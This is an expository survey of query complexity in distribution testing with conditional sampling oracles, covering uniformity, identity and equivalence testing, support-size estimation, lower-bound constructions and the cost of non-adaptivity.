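Let β be the fraction of its known probability that outcome i has lost, so that D(i) = (1 − β)·D*(i), with β = 0 if i has lost none. The average of β over draws from D* is the total variation distance, so it is at least ε. Many outcomes may have lost a little or a few may have lost a lot, so the tester makes about 8/ε draws and checks draw j for a loss of jε/4. (The paper measures distance without the factor of one half, and these numbers allow for that.) For ε = 0.1, it checks the first draw for a loss of 2.5% and the twentieth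 for a loss of 50%. As in the uniformity tester, it looks at many outcomes only when a rough comparison is enough.

The tester also needs outcomes with enough total probability to compare i with. Let G be the group consisting of i and every outcome after it when the outcomes are ordered from most to least probable under D*. The tester requires D*(G) to be at least a threshold α proportional to 1/(j·log(1/ε)). The product αβ is therefore about ε/log(1/ε) for every draw. With probability at least 1/5, at least one draw satisfies both of its requirements.

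Each comparison amounts to testing whether two coins have the same bias, where an answer counts as heads if it lands in a chosen part of the set. For coins with heads probabilities p and q, Falahatgar and colleagues measure the difference by (p − q)²/((p + q)(2 − p − q)), a version of the chi-squared distance. The number of tosses needed is about the reciprocal of this distance.

This is more precise than using p − q alone. Ignoring constant factors, it takes about 400 tosses to tell a coin with p = 0.5 from one with q = 0.55, but only about 40 to tell p = 0 from q = 0.05. The gap is the same, but a single head rules out p = 0. The test counts heads and tails for both coins and combines the counts in almost the same formula as the equivalence tester of Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues. For the known distribution, the tester generates the tosses itself.

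To find a distinguishing set, the tester groups the outcomes in G so that each group has a known probability between one and two times that of i. If i has lost a fraction β, there are three possibilities.

1. Most groups have lost less than half as large a fraction as i. The tester picks a group at random and queries it together with i, which now comes up too rarely. This takes about 1/β² queries.
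2. Most groups have lost at least half as large a fraction as i. Then G as a whole has lost a probability of about αβ, and too few ordinary samples land in it. Detecting this takes about 1/(αβ)² samples, or log²(1/ε)/ε².
3. Some groups have kept their probability and others have not. The tester then treats each group as a single outcome. The known probabilities of the groups differ by at most a factor of two, so the pair comparisons of uniformity testing work again, with groups in place of outcomes. This takes about 1/β² queries, times a logarithmic factor.

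Which possibility holds is not known in advance, so the tester runs all three checks and rejects if any of them finds a difference. Some of the checks need a number of queries proportional to 1/β². Since β is proportional to jε, that number falls from draw to draw in the ratio 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Over all the draws, these checks therefore use less than 1.65 times as many queries as they do for the first draw alone. The check on G uses only ordinary samples, and the same batch can be reused for every draw.

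The total is about log²(1/ε)·log(1/(εδ))/ε² queries, where δ is the probability of rejecting D when it equals D*. This is optimal apart from the logarithms, because uniformity testing is a special case of identity testing and requires 1/ε² queries. But a single run is only guaranteed to detect an ε-far distribution with probability 1/30, and raising that to 2/3 takes about 33 runs, with δ set to 0.01. For ε = 0.1, the logarithms raise the count from 100 queries to about 3,700, and the repetitions raise it to about 120,000. Testing with ordinary samples would take about 100 million at N = 2^40, with constants dropped in both cases.

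Kamath still reports that uniformity and identity testing each take about 1/ε² queries when each query can depend on earlier answers, and about log N when none can.

### Measuring the distance to a known distribution

An identity tester may reject a distribution that differs only slightly from D*, which is a serious limitation when nobody expects an exact match. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (2021) describes the tolerant version of the problem, in which the tester must accept if the distance is at most ε₁ and reject if it is at least ε₂. An algorithm that estimates the distance accurately enough solves this problem for any ε₁ and ε₂, and most work on conditional queries uses this approach.

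Canonne and colleagues gave an algorithm that estimates the distance from uniform using only pair queries and ordinary samples, with a number of queries that does not depend on N. But it needs about 1/ε^20 queries, or 10^20 at ε = 0.1. Ordinary sampling alone takes about N/(ε² log N) samples, or 4 trillion at the same ε and N = 2^40. Both estimates drop constants, and the first also drops logarithmic factors. Narayanan reduced the number of queries to about 1/ε², again using only pair queries and ordinary samples.

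Part of the improvement comes from a way to estimate the ratio of two probabilities with fewer queries. The tester queries {x, y} until x first comes up, and the number of times it sees y before then is, on average, exactly D(y)/D(x). One such run gives a very rough estimate, but it takes only a few queries when the two probabilities are similar, and the errors cancel when the tester averages over many different y. If it picks each y uniformly, D(y) averages 1/N, so the average count estimates 1/(N·D(x)), which gives an estimate of D(x). The tester can then compare other outcomes with x. Narayanan balances the remaining queries as the uniformity tester does. An outcome that deviates from 1/N by a relative amount γ needs about 1/γ² queries, but the tester needs to examine only about γ²/ε² such outcomes.

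For an arbitrary known distribution D*, Narayanan uses the fact that the distance equals 1 minus the average of min(1, D(i)/D*(i)), where i is drawn from D*. Estimating this average to within ε takes about 1/ε² draws, and measuring each ratio accurately takes about 1/ε² queries, so the total is about 1/ε⁴ queries. To measure a ratio, the algorithm groups the outcomes less probable than i into sets of similar known probability and finds what share of the combined probability belongs to i. It then estimates the combined probability from ordinary samples.

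Two deviations can cancel here. Outcome i may have a much larger share of the combined probability than D* predicts, while the combined probability is much smaller than predicted, so that D(i) is close to D*(i). An ordinary identity tester can reject on seeing either deviation, but an algorithm that estimates the distance must still produce an accurate estimate. Narayanan leaves out i and everything less probable, since D gives them so little probability that they hardly affect the result, and measures the distance on the rest.

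Earlier results implied an algorithm that makes about log⁵N/ε⁵ queries. Ignoring constants and further logarithmic factors, that is 1.6 trillion queries at N = 2^40 and ε = 0.1, not far below the 4 trillion ordinary samples, while 1/ε⁴ is 10,000. Narayanan left open whether 1/ε⁴ could be reduced to 1/ε², the only known lower bound. Adar and colleagues still listed 1/ε⁴ as the best result in 2025.

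## Comparing two unknown distributions and estimating support size

The number of queries needed for identity testing does not depend on N, because the tester can use the description of D* to choose which outcomes to combine into a comparison set. When both distributions are unknown, the tester has no such description and must use queries to find out how large a comparison set should be. This search makes the number of queries grow with N, but only in proportion to log log N. Estimating the probability of a single outcome or the support size requires the same kind of search.

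### Searching for the right scale

Suppose N = 2^40 and an outcome x has probability 2^−30. Half of the probability lies on 2^39 light outcomes with probability 2^−40 each, and the rest lies on a few hundred much heavier outcomes. As in identity testing, the tester should compare x with a set about as likely as x, such as 1,024 light outcomes. Without a description of the distribution, the tester can't tell which outcomes are light, but it can build the set at random by including each outcome with the same probability, and then it only has to choose that probability.

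| Chance of inclusion | Light outcomes in the set | Their total, relative to x | How often x comes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^−20 | 524,288 | 512 | 0.2% |
| 2^−29 | 1,024 | 1 | 50% |
| 2^−39 | 1 | 1/1,024 | 99.9% |

Only chances near 2^−29 are useful. At the other two, x comes up almost never or almost always, and raising its probability by 50% would not change that.

The right chance is the probability of x divided by the total probability of all outcomes no more likely than x. It lies between 1/N and 1, because there are at most N such outcomes and none is more likely than x. The tester needs this chance only to within a constant factor, so it can consider only powers of two. There are about log N of these in general, and 41 when N = 2^40.

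Trying every candidate would multiply the number of queries by log N. Binary search is faster, because a wrong guess shows whether the chance should be higher or lower. At a chance of 2^−20, x comes up about once in 513 queries, so the set is too heavy and the next guess must be lower. At 2^−30, x comes up two-thirds of the time, which is close enough. Six steps are enough for 41 candidates, and about log log N are enough in general.

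### Equivalence testing from log⁵N to log log N

The equivalence tester that Canonne and colleagues published with the model in 2012 estimates the probabilities of individual outcomes under both distributions, and each estimate takes a number of queries polynomial in log N. The tester makes about log⁵N/ε⁴ queries in total. If we use natural logarithms and ignore constants and further logarithmic factors, that is 160 billion queries at N = 2^40 and ε = 0.1, compared with 2.3 billion ordinary samples. By these formulas, the tester improves on ordinary sampling at this ε only when N is above roughly 2^52.

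In 2015 Falahatgar and colleagues introduced the binary search. Their tester works largely with the average of the two unknown distributions, P and Q, which it can sample by tossing a coin to decide which oracle to query. It draws about 1/ε outcomes from this average and does the following for each outcome i.

1. Put every other outcome into a set S with the chance currently under trial.
2. Draw from S repeatedly, compare each outcome drawn with i in pair queries, and remove it from S if it is clearly heavier than i.
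3. Query S together with i under P and under Q, and reject if i has a different share of the answers.
4. Lower the chance if i comes up too rarely in S and raise it otherwise, then start again.

Step 3 compares i's share of S under P with its share under Q. If i and all the outcomes no heavier than i are each 20% more likely under Q than under P, these shares are equal and the tester detects no difference. Falahatgar and colleagues therefore measure the relative difference (P − Q)/(P + Q), once for i alone and once for i and all the no-heavier outcomes as a group. They prove that if P and Q are ε-far, these two values differ by at least ε/2 on average over the draws of i.

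The tester can't remove exactly the outcomes heavier than i, because telling an outcome slightly heavier than i from one slightly lighter would take too many queries. It is sure to remove outcomes at least four times as likely as i, but it may miss those between one and four times as likely. These can spoil the comparison with S, so the tester also compares i directly with individual outcomes drawn from S.

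Step 4 shows whether to move up or down, but not when a guess is good. The tester therefore has to make the whole comparison at each of the log log N guesses. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the total is about (log log N)/ε⁵ queries, or 530,000 at N = 2^40 and ε = 0.1 with base-2 logarithms.

### Estimating the probability of one outcome

Adar and colleagues avoid this multiplication by first finding the rough scale and then measuring precisely. Their basic tool is mass estimation, which is estimating the probability of a given outcome x within a factor of 1 ± ε.

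The algorithm starts from a target set that contains every outcome no heavier than x and none that is 1.2 times as heavy or more. It decides whether an outcome y belongs only when needed, by querying {x, y} many times and measuring y's share of the answers. The expected share is at most 1/2 if y is no heavier than x, and at least 6/11 if y is at least 1.2 times as heavy. The algorithm draws a random threshold between these values and accepts y if its share is below the threshold. Outcomes slightly heavier than x may be accepted or rejected, but the algorithm records each decision and reuses it.

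The algorithm next thins the target set at random, keeping each outcome with probability α, until the remaining set is about as likely as x. The oracle only accepts sets that the algorithm can write down, so the algorithm thins the whole domain instead, queries the result together with x, and discards any answer outside the target set. On average it needs at most 20/w draws for each usable answer, where w is the combined probability of x and the target set.

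Because x comes up less often as α grows, the algorithm can find α by searching for the power of 1/2 at which x makes up about 9% of the usable answers, averaged over many random sets. Each comparison may give the wrong direction, and one early mistake would ruin an ordinary binary search. Repeating every comparison until any mistake is unlikely would add a factor of log log log N. Adar and colleagues instead let the search backtrack. It checks both ends and the middle of each range of candidates, and if the target appears to lie outside the range, it returns to the larger range it came from. Each step goes in the right direction with probability at least 97%, so a search with about 20 times the usual number of steps ends in the right place with probability at least 2/3.

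Once α is known, the algorithm can estimate x's probability. It uses ordinary samples to estimate how likely the target set is, and conditional samples to estimate how likely the thinned set is relative to x. On average, the thinned set has α times the probability of the whole target set. In the example above, the target set has probability 1/2, and with α = 2^−29 the thinned set is on average as likely as x. The estimate of x's probability is therefore 2^−29 × 1/2 = 2^−30, which is correct.

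Like any mass estimator, the method has to exempt some light outcomes. In this case, the reason is that ordinary samples almost never land on x or its target set when their combined probability is tiny. Adar and colleagues fix a limit c and allow the answer "too low" when x and the outcomes no heavier than x have a total probability below c. The set of exempt outcomes then depends only on the distribution, not on the randomness of a particular run.

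The expected number of queries for an outcome drawn from the distribution itself is about log log N + 1/ε⁴, up to factors logarithmic in 1/ε and 1/c. For a worst-case outcome, it is about log log N + 1/(ε²c) + 1/ε⁵. The log log N term is now separate because the search for α needs only a fixed accuracy.

The published constants are unrealistic. Even the rough version of the test for whether y belongs to the target set uses about 2 × 10^22 queries on a single pair. At N = 2^40, an algorithm could learn the whole distribution from far fewer ordinary samples.

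### From one outcome to a whole distribution

Equivalence testing is simple once mass estimation is available. The test of Adar and colleagues draws 3/ε outcomes from P, estimates the probability of each under both P and Q, and rejects if the two estimates for any outcome differ by more than a fraction ε/4. If P and Q are ε-far, P assigns a total probability above ε/2 to outcomes that are less likely under Q by a fraction of at least ε/2. For ε = 0.1, the test draws 30 outcomes and finds such a difference with probability about 0.73 if the estimates are accurate.

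If an outcome drawn from P is extremely unlikely under Q, estimating its probability under Q takes the larger, worst-case number of queries. This rarely happens when P and Q are equal, so the test rejects if it makes more than a fixed multiple of the number of queries expected in that case. The total is about log log N/ε + 1/ε⁵ queries, up to factors logarithmic in 1/ε.

At N = 2^40 and ε = 0.1, the first term is 53 and the second is 100,000, so the domain size contributes almost nothing to the total. At this accuracy, the first term would be larger only if log log N exceeded 10,000.

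Estimating the distance between P and Q takes about log log N/ε² + 1/ε⁷ queries. The algorithm averages the relative shortfall, max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x)), over about 1/ε² draws from P, does the same with P and Q swapped, and averages the two results. It can't use a budget, because it must also be accurate when P and Q differ.

Measuring a distance takes many more ordinary samples than testing equivalence, but the number of conditional samples needed for either task depends on N only through log log N. Adar and colleagues describe this similarity between a test and its corresponding estimation problem as uncommon.

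### Why the search is unavoidable

At a 2014 workshop in Bertinoro, Eldar Fischer asked how many conditional queries equivalence testing needs. Uniformity and identity testing need a constant number for fixed ε, but Acharya, Canonne and Kamath (2018) proved in *A Chasm Between Identity and Equivalence Testing with Conditional Queries* that equivalence testing needs at least about √(log log N). With ordinary sampling, by contrast, identity and equivalence testing both require a number of samples that grows as a power of N.

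Mass estimation is the simplest illustration of why the scale is hard to find. Adar and colleagues choose a secret integer k between about a third and two-thirds of log N, include each outcome in a set K with probability 2^−k, and make the distribution uniform on K. Every outcome in K then has probability close to 2^k/N, so a good estimate of any one of these probabilities reveals k.

Suppose an algorithm queries a set containing s outcomes that it has learned nothing about. Roughly s/2^k of them are in K. If s is far below 2^k, probably none are, and the oracle can only return an outcome the algorithm has already seen, if the set contains one. If s is far above 2^k, many are, and the oracle almost certainly returns a new one. In both cases the algorithm learns only whether s is above or below 2^k. It would learn more from a value of s near 2^k, but Adar and colleagues show that an algorithm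 with few queries rarely chooses one.

Each query therefore gives as much information as one step of a binary search. At N = 2^40, k can take 15 values, from 13 to 27, so any method that uses such comparisons to find k more than half the time needs at least three of them. For large N, this minimum grows in proportion to log log N.

Equivalence testing needs more elaborate examples, because two uniform distributions on different sets are easy to tell apart with pair queries. Acharya and colleagues compare a pair of identical random distributions with a pair generated by a similar random process to be far apart.

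In such a pair, the outcomes might be divided into many groups, each 1,000 times as large as the one before, with the size of the smallest kept secret. Under P, all groups have the same total probability, spread evenly over their members. Q is made by pairing up neighbouring groups and moving half of one group's probability to the other in each pair, with a coin toss deciding the direction. The distance between P and Q is exactly 1/4.

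Pair queries reveal almost nothing about this difference. Under either distribution, two outcomes from the same group are equally likely, and an outcome from a smaller group is at least 333 times as likely as one from a larger group, so it comes up more than 99% of the time when the two are compared. Counting how many samples fall into each group doesn't help either, because with enough groups a small number of samples will almost never include two from neighbouring groups. A random comparison set of the right size would work, since an outcome's own probability has changed by half while the total probability of the lighter outcomes has changed much less. But the right size depends on the secret group size, so the tester has to search for it.

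### Closing the gap between the bounds

The square root in the bound of Acharya and colleagues comes from how they count what a tester can learn. Whether two distributions are equal doesn't depend on how the outcomes are labelled, so a tester can ignore the labels without loss. It then learns from each answer only whether that answer repeats each earlier answer and whether it belongs to each earlier query set. This gives two bits per earlier query, or 2(i − 1) bits for query i. Over q queries the total is q(q − 1) bits, so the tester's possible courses of action form a decision tree with up to about 2^(q²) nodes.

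The tree needs at least about √(log N) nodes to tell the two kinds of pairs apart, which gives a lower bound on q of only order √(log log N). Counting the nodes more carefully cannot improve this bound, because a tree can be that large. For eight years, the best upper bound was therefore the square of the best lower bound in its dependence on N.

Chakraborty, Chakraborty and Kumar (2023), in *Tight Lower Bound on Equivalence Testing in Conditional Sampling Model*, raised the lower bound to log log N, up to a factor polynomial in log log log N. They define a weaker kind of query that is easier to analyse, prove the bound for it, and show that this query is roughly as powerful as an ordinary conditional query for equivalence testing. This almost settles the growth with N, although the proof fixes ε at 1/4. The dependence on ε was still open in 2025, between a lower bound of 1/ε² and an upper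 bound of 1/ε⁵ from Adar and colleagues.

This progress concerns growth rates and makes little difference to actual numbers. At N = 2^40, log log N is 5.3 and its square root is 2.3. Even at N = 2^65,536, they are only 16 and 4.

Some properties that don't depend on labels take more than log log N queries to test. Adar and colleagues construct one, a property of a single distribution, that takes at least about log N/ε queries. In terms of N, this is nearly as many as it takes to learn the full list of probabilities without their labels.

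### Estimating support size by thinning

Two distributions can be close in distance but have very different support sizes, because support size counts every possible outcome, however unlikely. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and Kumar give the example of a distribution with all its probability on one outcome and another that moves a small probability ε from that outcome to K others. The distance between them is only ε, but the second support is K + 1 times as large as the first. Results about equivalence testing therefore don't carry over to support size.

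The algorithm is nevertheless similar, and even simpler, because it only has to check whether a set contains any outcome with positive probability. Under the failure rule, in which the oracle reports failure if a set has probability zero, it can do this with one query, as long as it may continue after a failure. Group testing uses the same kind of check to determine whether a pool of individuals contains at least one who is defective.

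Let s be the unknown support size. The algorithm includes each outcome in the domain with probability 1/α and queries the resulting set. The set misses the whole support with probability (1 − 1/α)^s, or about e^(−s/α). This probability is about 37% when α = s, 2% when α = s/4, and 78% when α = 4s. A few repetitions at each value of α show whether it is too small or too large, so a binary search over the powers of two up to N finds the right scale in about log log N steps.

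To get a precise estimate, the algorithm stays at this scale and queries many random sets. If a fraction f of them is empty, the estimate of s is −α·ln f. With α near s, the typical relative error after m queries is 1.3/√m, so about 170 queries reduce it to 10%. The algorithm ignores which outcome the oracle returns. But it needs very large sets, with about N/s members, so it would need many more queries if the size of a query set were limited.

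Chakraborty, Kumar and Meel point out that, by a result of Falahatgar and colleagues on emptiness questions, about log log N + 1/ε² queries are enough to estimate the support size within a factor of 1 + ε. This holds however small the non-zero probabilities are.

The uniform rule makes that guarantee impossible, because a set with probability zero gives the same answers as a set of outcomes that have equal, tiny probabilities. Acharya and colleagues work under this rule, so they assume that every non-zero probability is at least a fixed fraction of 1/N. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, their algorithm then needs about log log N/ε³ queries, or 5,300 at N = 2^40 and ε = 0.1.

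The table compares ordinary and conditional sampling at these values of N and ε. It leaves out constants and further logarithmic factors, and the logarithms in log log N are base 2. The support-size row assumes the failure rule for conditional queries.

| Problem | Ordinary samples | Formula for conditional queries | Conditional queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | 2.3 billion | log log N/ε + 1/ε⁵ | 100,000 |
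| Distance between two unknown distributions | at least 4 trillion | log log N/ε² + 1/ε⁷ | 10 million |
| Support size | 210 billion | log log N + 1/ε² | 105 |

The conditional algorithm also gives a stronger guarantee for support size. Its estimate is within 10% of the true size, whatever that size is. The estimate from 210 billion ordinary samples is only accurate to ±N/10, or about 110 billion outcomes, so it is of little use when the support is a million.

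The difference grows quickly with domain size. When N increases from 2^40 to 2^80, the number of ordinary samples for equivalence testing grows by a factor of about 100 million, while the number of conditional queries given by the formula increases by ten.

### A guessing game as a lower bound

Until 2022, the best lower bound for support size was also √(log log N), from the same kind of decision-tree argument. Chakraborty, Kumar and Meel improved it to log log N using a game between two players, Alice and Bob. Alice picks a random whole number k between 1 and log N and sends Bob a message from which he has to work out k. Shannon's source coding theorem gives the minimum average length of such a message, which is about log log N bits. When N = 2^40, k has 40 possible values, so Alice needs 5.3 bits. Allowing Bob to fail a third of the time lowers this only by a constant factor.

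Alice can use an algorithm for support size to write the message. Each k has a distribution on the outcomes 1 to 2^k whose probabilities halve from one outcome to the next, except that the last two are equal so that the total is 1. For k = 2, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Alice runs the algorithm on the distribution for the chosen k and sends Bob the oracle's answers. Bob runs the same algorithm with the same random choices, using these answers, and gets an estimate of the support size. The possible sizes are powers of two, so an estimate within a factor of 4/3 identifies k.

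Writing out an answer in full could take 40 bits at N = 2^40, which would make the message too long for the argument to prove anything. But Bob can work out which set the algorithm queried, so Alice sends only the answer's position in that set, plus a signal for failure. The position takes about two bits on average because the probabilities halve, so the smallest member of the set comes up at least half the time, provided it is in the support, and each later position is less likely. If the algorithm makes t queries, the message length is proportional to t. Since the message needs about log log N bits, t must be at least proportional to log log N.

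The bound still holds if the oracle reveals the probability of each outcome it returns. The probability of outcome j is 2^−j unless j is the last outcome, so Alice can send it with one extra bit. Revealed probabilities let an algorithm compute 1/D(x) for each draw x from D, and the average of 1/D(x) over such draws is exactly the support size. But the algorithm can't estimate that average well for these distributions, because every outcome contributes equally to it and nearly all outcomes are too unlikely ever to appear in a draw.

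That feature is also a weakness of the proof. At N = 2^40, the smallest probability in the hardest case is about 2^(-10^12). Chakraborty, Chakraborty and Kumar object that work on distribution testing usually excludes such small probabilities, and they prove a similar lower bound in which every non-zero probability is at least 1/N.

Chakraborty, Kumar and Meel prove that reaching accuracy ε requires at least about 1/(ε² log(1/ε)) queries, a factor of log(1/ε) below the upper bound. This proof uses another communication problem, Gap-Hamming distance, in which two players must decide whether their bit strings differ in clearly more or clearly fewer than half of the positions.

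### The conjecture for the strongest oracle

The guessing game fails for conditional evaluation, which also reveals the total probability of the query set. The set of all powers of two, {2, 4, 8, …}, has total probability 1/2 for k = 1, 3/8 for k = 2, about 0.3203 for k = 3 and about 0.3164 for k = 4. Every k gives a different value, so a single query is enough to identify k and therefore the support size.

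Chakraborty, Kumar and Meel replace these fixed distributions with random ones, whose probabilities still tend to fall exponentially but vary continuously, so the total probability of a set no longer reveals k. They show that each answer provides only a constant amount of information about k, but the proof works only if any two query sets are either disjoint or nested. Simulating t arbitrary queries with such sets can take 2^t queries. The lower bound for arbitrary sets therefore drops from log log N to log log log N, while the best upper bound is still log log N.

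In 2022 they conjectured that log log N is the correct bound for this oracle too, which would mean that knowing exact probabilities gives no real advantage in estimating support size. The question is open only when the oracle's answers are exact. If it reports total probabilities with a small relative error, that error hides the differences between the values for larger k, and an extension of the guessing game again gives a lower bound of log log N.

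## What is lost when all queries must be fixed in advance

Most of the testers described so far choose some of their queries based on earlier answers. The uniformity tester draws an outcome and then pairs it with another, and the equivalence tester changes the density of its comparison set after each guess. A non-adaptive tester must fix all its query sets before the oracle answers any of them, so the sets can depend only on N, ε and the tester's coin tosses.

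Fixing all queries in advance changes nothing for testers that use ordinary samples, because every query is on the whole domain. Chakraborty and colleagues call such testers non-adaptive by definition.

With a fixed list, the tester can send all its queries at once instead of waiting for each answer, a practical advantage that *Equivalence Testing* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) emphasises.

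The rule for sets with probability zero matters more for non-adaptive testers than for adaptive ones. Kamath and Tzamos (2018) point out in *ANACONDA* that non-adaptive queries would be no stronger than ordinary samples under the failure rule. The results below therefore use the uniform rule, under which the oracle returns a uniformly random member of any queried set that has probability zero.

### Hiding the support at a random scale

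Chakraborty and colleagues proved that non-adaptive uniformity testing takes at least about log log N queries, and suspected that the true number was closer to log N. Acharya and colleagues confirmed this with a family of distributions that are easy to recognise adaptively. To draw a distribution D from this family, they pick a size s at random from a geometric sequence between N^(1/4) and N^(3/4) and make D uniform on a random set of s outcomes.

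D assigns zero probability to nearly all of the domain, so it is almost as far from uniform as a distribution can be. An adaptive tester can detect this with a few pair queries, as in the earlier half-domain example, but a tester with a fixed list of queries must choose all its sets before it has sampled any element of the support.

Suppose N = 2^40 and s = 2^20, and the tester queries a random set ten times.

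- A set of 2^10 outcomes almost certainly misses the support. The oracle then returns uniformly random members, as it would if D were uniform.
- A set of 2^35 outcomes contains about 33,000 members of the support. Ten queries almost always return ten different outcomes, and since the support is itself random, these look like random members of the set.
- A set of 2^21 outcomes contains about two members of the support. The same few outcomes keep coming back, which would practically never happen if D were uniform.

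Only a set with a size near N/s is informative. There are about log N possible scales for s, and each set suits only a few of them, so a list of far fewer than log N sets probably contains none of the right size. Acharya and colleagues also have to show that many nearly suitable sets are not informative in combination. They prove that, for most values of s, the list contains few sets close to the right size, and that the influence of the others shrinks geometrically with their distance from that size. Choosing the list at random doesn't help, because if every fixed list fails on most of these distributions, a random list must fail on at least one of them.

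This result is about how the number of queries needed grows with N. The proof rules out testers that make up to (log N)/80,000 queries, which is less than one query unless N is at least 2^80,000.

The argument also applies to estimating support size. Any non-adaptive algorithm that estimates it to within a constant factor needs at least about log N queries, whereas an adaptive one can do it with log log N.

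### Random sets at random densities

Since the right scale is unknown, a good list should contain sets of every scale. Chakraborty and colleagues built the first such testers. Acharya and colleagues give the testers' query complexity as log⁵N/ε⁶, while Kamath and Tzamos give it as log^12.5 N/ε^17. Kamath and Tzamos replaced these testers with a much simpler algorithm, ANACONDA.

1. Pick a random power of two, r, between 2 and N².
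2. Build a set by including each outcome with probability 1/r.
3. Query the set m times under each distribution. (If one distribution is known, the tester generates those answers itself.)
4. Reject if any outcome's share of the answers differs noticeably between the two distributions.
5. Repeat with T independent sets, and accept if none of them leads to a rejection.

No step uses an earlier answer to choose a set, so the tester can draw all T sets first.

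Two extreme cases show why the density has to vary. If a single outcome has ε extra probability, it stands out when the tester queries the whole domain. If half the outcomes are slightly more probable than the other half, no outcome stands out in a large set, but one may stand out in a set of two, as in the earlier example with pair queries.

Most distributions lie in between. Suppose N = 2^40 and 2^20 of the outcomes share an extra probability of 0.1, taken evenly from the rest of the domain. Each of these heavy outcomes has a probability of about one in ten million. A random set with density 2^−20 has about a million members, and on average one of them is heavy. If the set contains exactly one heavy outcome, that outcome makes up about 10% of the answers, compared with one in a million under the uniform distribution.

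In this way the tester turns a difference spread over many outcomes into a large difference in one outcome. This takes far fewer queries to detect, because the tester can estimate every member's share to within ε with about 1/ε² queries, however large the set is. For uniformity testing, Kamath and Tzamos prove that a random set shows a difference of order ε with probability at least about 1/log N, so about log N sets are enough, for a total of about (log N)/ε² queries.

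The identity tester splits the domain into about log N buckets on which the known distribution is nearly uniform and tests each bucket, which raises the total number of queries to log²N/ε².

Equivalence testing took many more queries. An outcome's share of a set changes only if its probability and the probability of the rest of the set change by different proportions. When both distributions are unknown, the two changes can largely cancel. Kamath and Tzamos could guarantee only that a random set shows a difference of about ε/log³N with probability about 1/log⁶N. The tester therefore needs log⁶N sets and log⁶N/ε² queries on each, or log¹²N/ε² in total. With base-2 logarithms and constants dropped, that is 1.7 × 10^21 queries at N = 2^40 and ε = 0.1, compared with 2.3 billion ordinary samples. By these formulas, the tester needs fewer queries than ordinary sampling needs samples at this ε only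 when N is above roughly 2^130.

### From log^12 N to log N

In October 2026 Kamath reduced the number of queries for equivalence testing to about log N/ε² by making two small changes to the earlier algorithm.

The first is to measure relative instead of absolute differences, an idea from the adaptive tester of Falahatgar and colleagues. The score of each outcome in a set is the chi-squared distance between its shares of the set under the two distributions. Their tester uses the same distance for coins. The score runs from 0 to 1, and detecting a score of t takes about 1/t queries.

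The second change is in how the tester divides its queries among the sets. Kamath uses Levin's work-investment strategy, as refined by Berman, Raskhodnikova and Yaroslavtsev. Kamath proves that if the distributions are ε-far, the highest score in a random set is on average at least about ε²/log N, or 1/4,000 at N = 2^40 and ε = 0.1 (ignoring constants and smaller factors here and below). An average of 1/4,000 could mean that one set in 4,000 has a score of 1 and the rest have 0, in which case the tester should try 4,000 sets with one query each. It could also mean that every set has a score of 1/4,000, in which case 4,000 queries on one set are enough. To cover both cases, the algorithm queries 4,000 sets once each, 2,000 sets twice each, and so on, ending with one set that it queries 4,000 times. These 13 rounds take about 52,000 queries, whereas making 4,000 queries on each of 4,000 sets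 would take 16 million.

To bound the average score, Kamath reverses the order of the adaptive argument. Falahatgar and colleagues draw an outcome and then look for a density that suits it, meaning one close to the outcome's probability. Kamath starts with a density and considers the outcomes whose probabilities are close to it. If the random set includes such an outcome, that outcome is the set's heaviest member with probability at least 1/4. Only one outcome can be the heaviest, so Kamath can add up the contributions of different outcomes.

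The constants in the proof are so large that, at N = 2^40 and ε = 0.1, the first round alone requires about 23 billion sets, ten times the number of ordinary samples in the estimate above.

Kamath also proves that about log N/ε² queries are necessary. The proof again hides the support at a random scale, but now P and Q have the same support. Either both are uniform on it, or a random half of the probabilities in P are multiplied by 1 + ε and the other half by 1 − ε, with the two factors swapped in Q. A query set with at most one member of the support gives the same answers in both cases. In a set with many, the random increases and decreases largely cancel. The random scale contributes the factor log N to the bound, and the small changes contribute 1/ε².

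The paper states that Kamath developed the algorithm and its analysis in collaboration with an AI model. The model's early output did not credit ideas to earlier papers or identify some of its lemmas as variants of known results. Kamath tried to correct this when writing the paper and takes full responsibility for it.

### The three kinds of access compared

The table shows how many queries the best known testers need, according to Kamath. The numbers in brackets are for N = 2^40 and ε = 0.1, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constants and smaller factors.

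| Access | Uniformity | Identity | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary samples | √N/ε² (100 million) | √N/ε² (100 million) | max(N^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), √N/ε²) (2.3 billion) |
| Conditional, non-adaptive | log N/ε² (4,000) | log N/ε² (4,000) | log N/ε² (4,000) |
| Conditional, adaptive | 1/ε² (100) | 1/ε² (100) | log log N/ε + 1/ε⁵ (100,000) |

In the uniformity column, increasing the domain size N from 2^40 to 2^80 multiplies the number of ordinary samples by about a million, doubles the number of non-adaptive queries, and leaves the number of adaptive queries unchanged. Most of the saving therefore comes from being able to choose subsets, even before seeing any answers.

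In the middle row, all three problems take about the same number of queries, whereas in the other two rows the number needed for equivalence testing grows faster with N than the number needed for identity testing. Kamath and Tzamos wrote in 2018 that they would be surprised if equivalence testing were no harder than uniformity or identity testing for non-adaptive testers.

Adaptivity cannot make equivalence testing require more queries, because an adaptive tester can ignore the answers and work through a fixed list. The adaptive figure in the last column is as high as 100,000 because the best known adaptive tester depends so badly on ε. At ε = 0.1, its formula gives fewer queries than the formula for Kamath's non-adaptive tester only when log N exceeds about 1,000. The lower bound for adaptive testers is only log log N + 1/ε², or about 105, so it does not rule out a much better adaptive tester.

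For non-adaptive uniformity and identity testing, it is known how the number of queries grows with N, but not how it depends on N and ε together. Kamath lists a lower bound of log N + 1/ε², or 140 queries in this example. Acharya and colleagues state a bound of (log N)/ε for uniformity, which would be 400. They derive it by mixing a hard distribution D with the uniform distribution and simulating conditional queries to the mixture. But to simulate a query on a set S, the probability of taking the answer from D must depend on D(S), the probability of S under D, which the oracle does not report. This may be why Kamath, a co-author of that paper, lists the other bound.

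### How many rounds are enough

*An Adaptivity Hierarchy Theorem for Property Testing* (2017) defines testers that fall between a fixed list of queries and full adaptivity. They send their queries in batches, and each batch may depend on the answers to earlier ones. One round of adaptivity means two batches.

Identity testing needs only one round of adaptivity. Kamath observes that the tester of Falahatgar and colleagues, which uses about 1/ε² queries, can work in two batches. The first draws outcomes from the unknown distribution, and the second queries sets built around them. This also explains why the hidden support defeats only a fixed list of queries, since a single draw in the first batch reveals one of its members.

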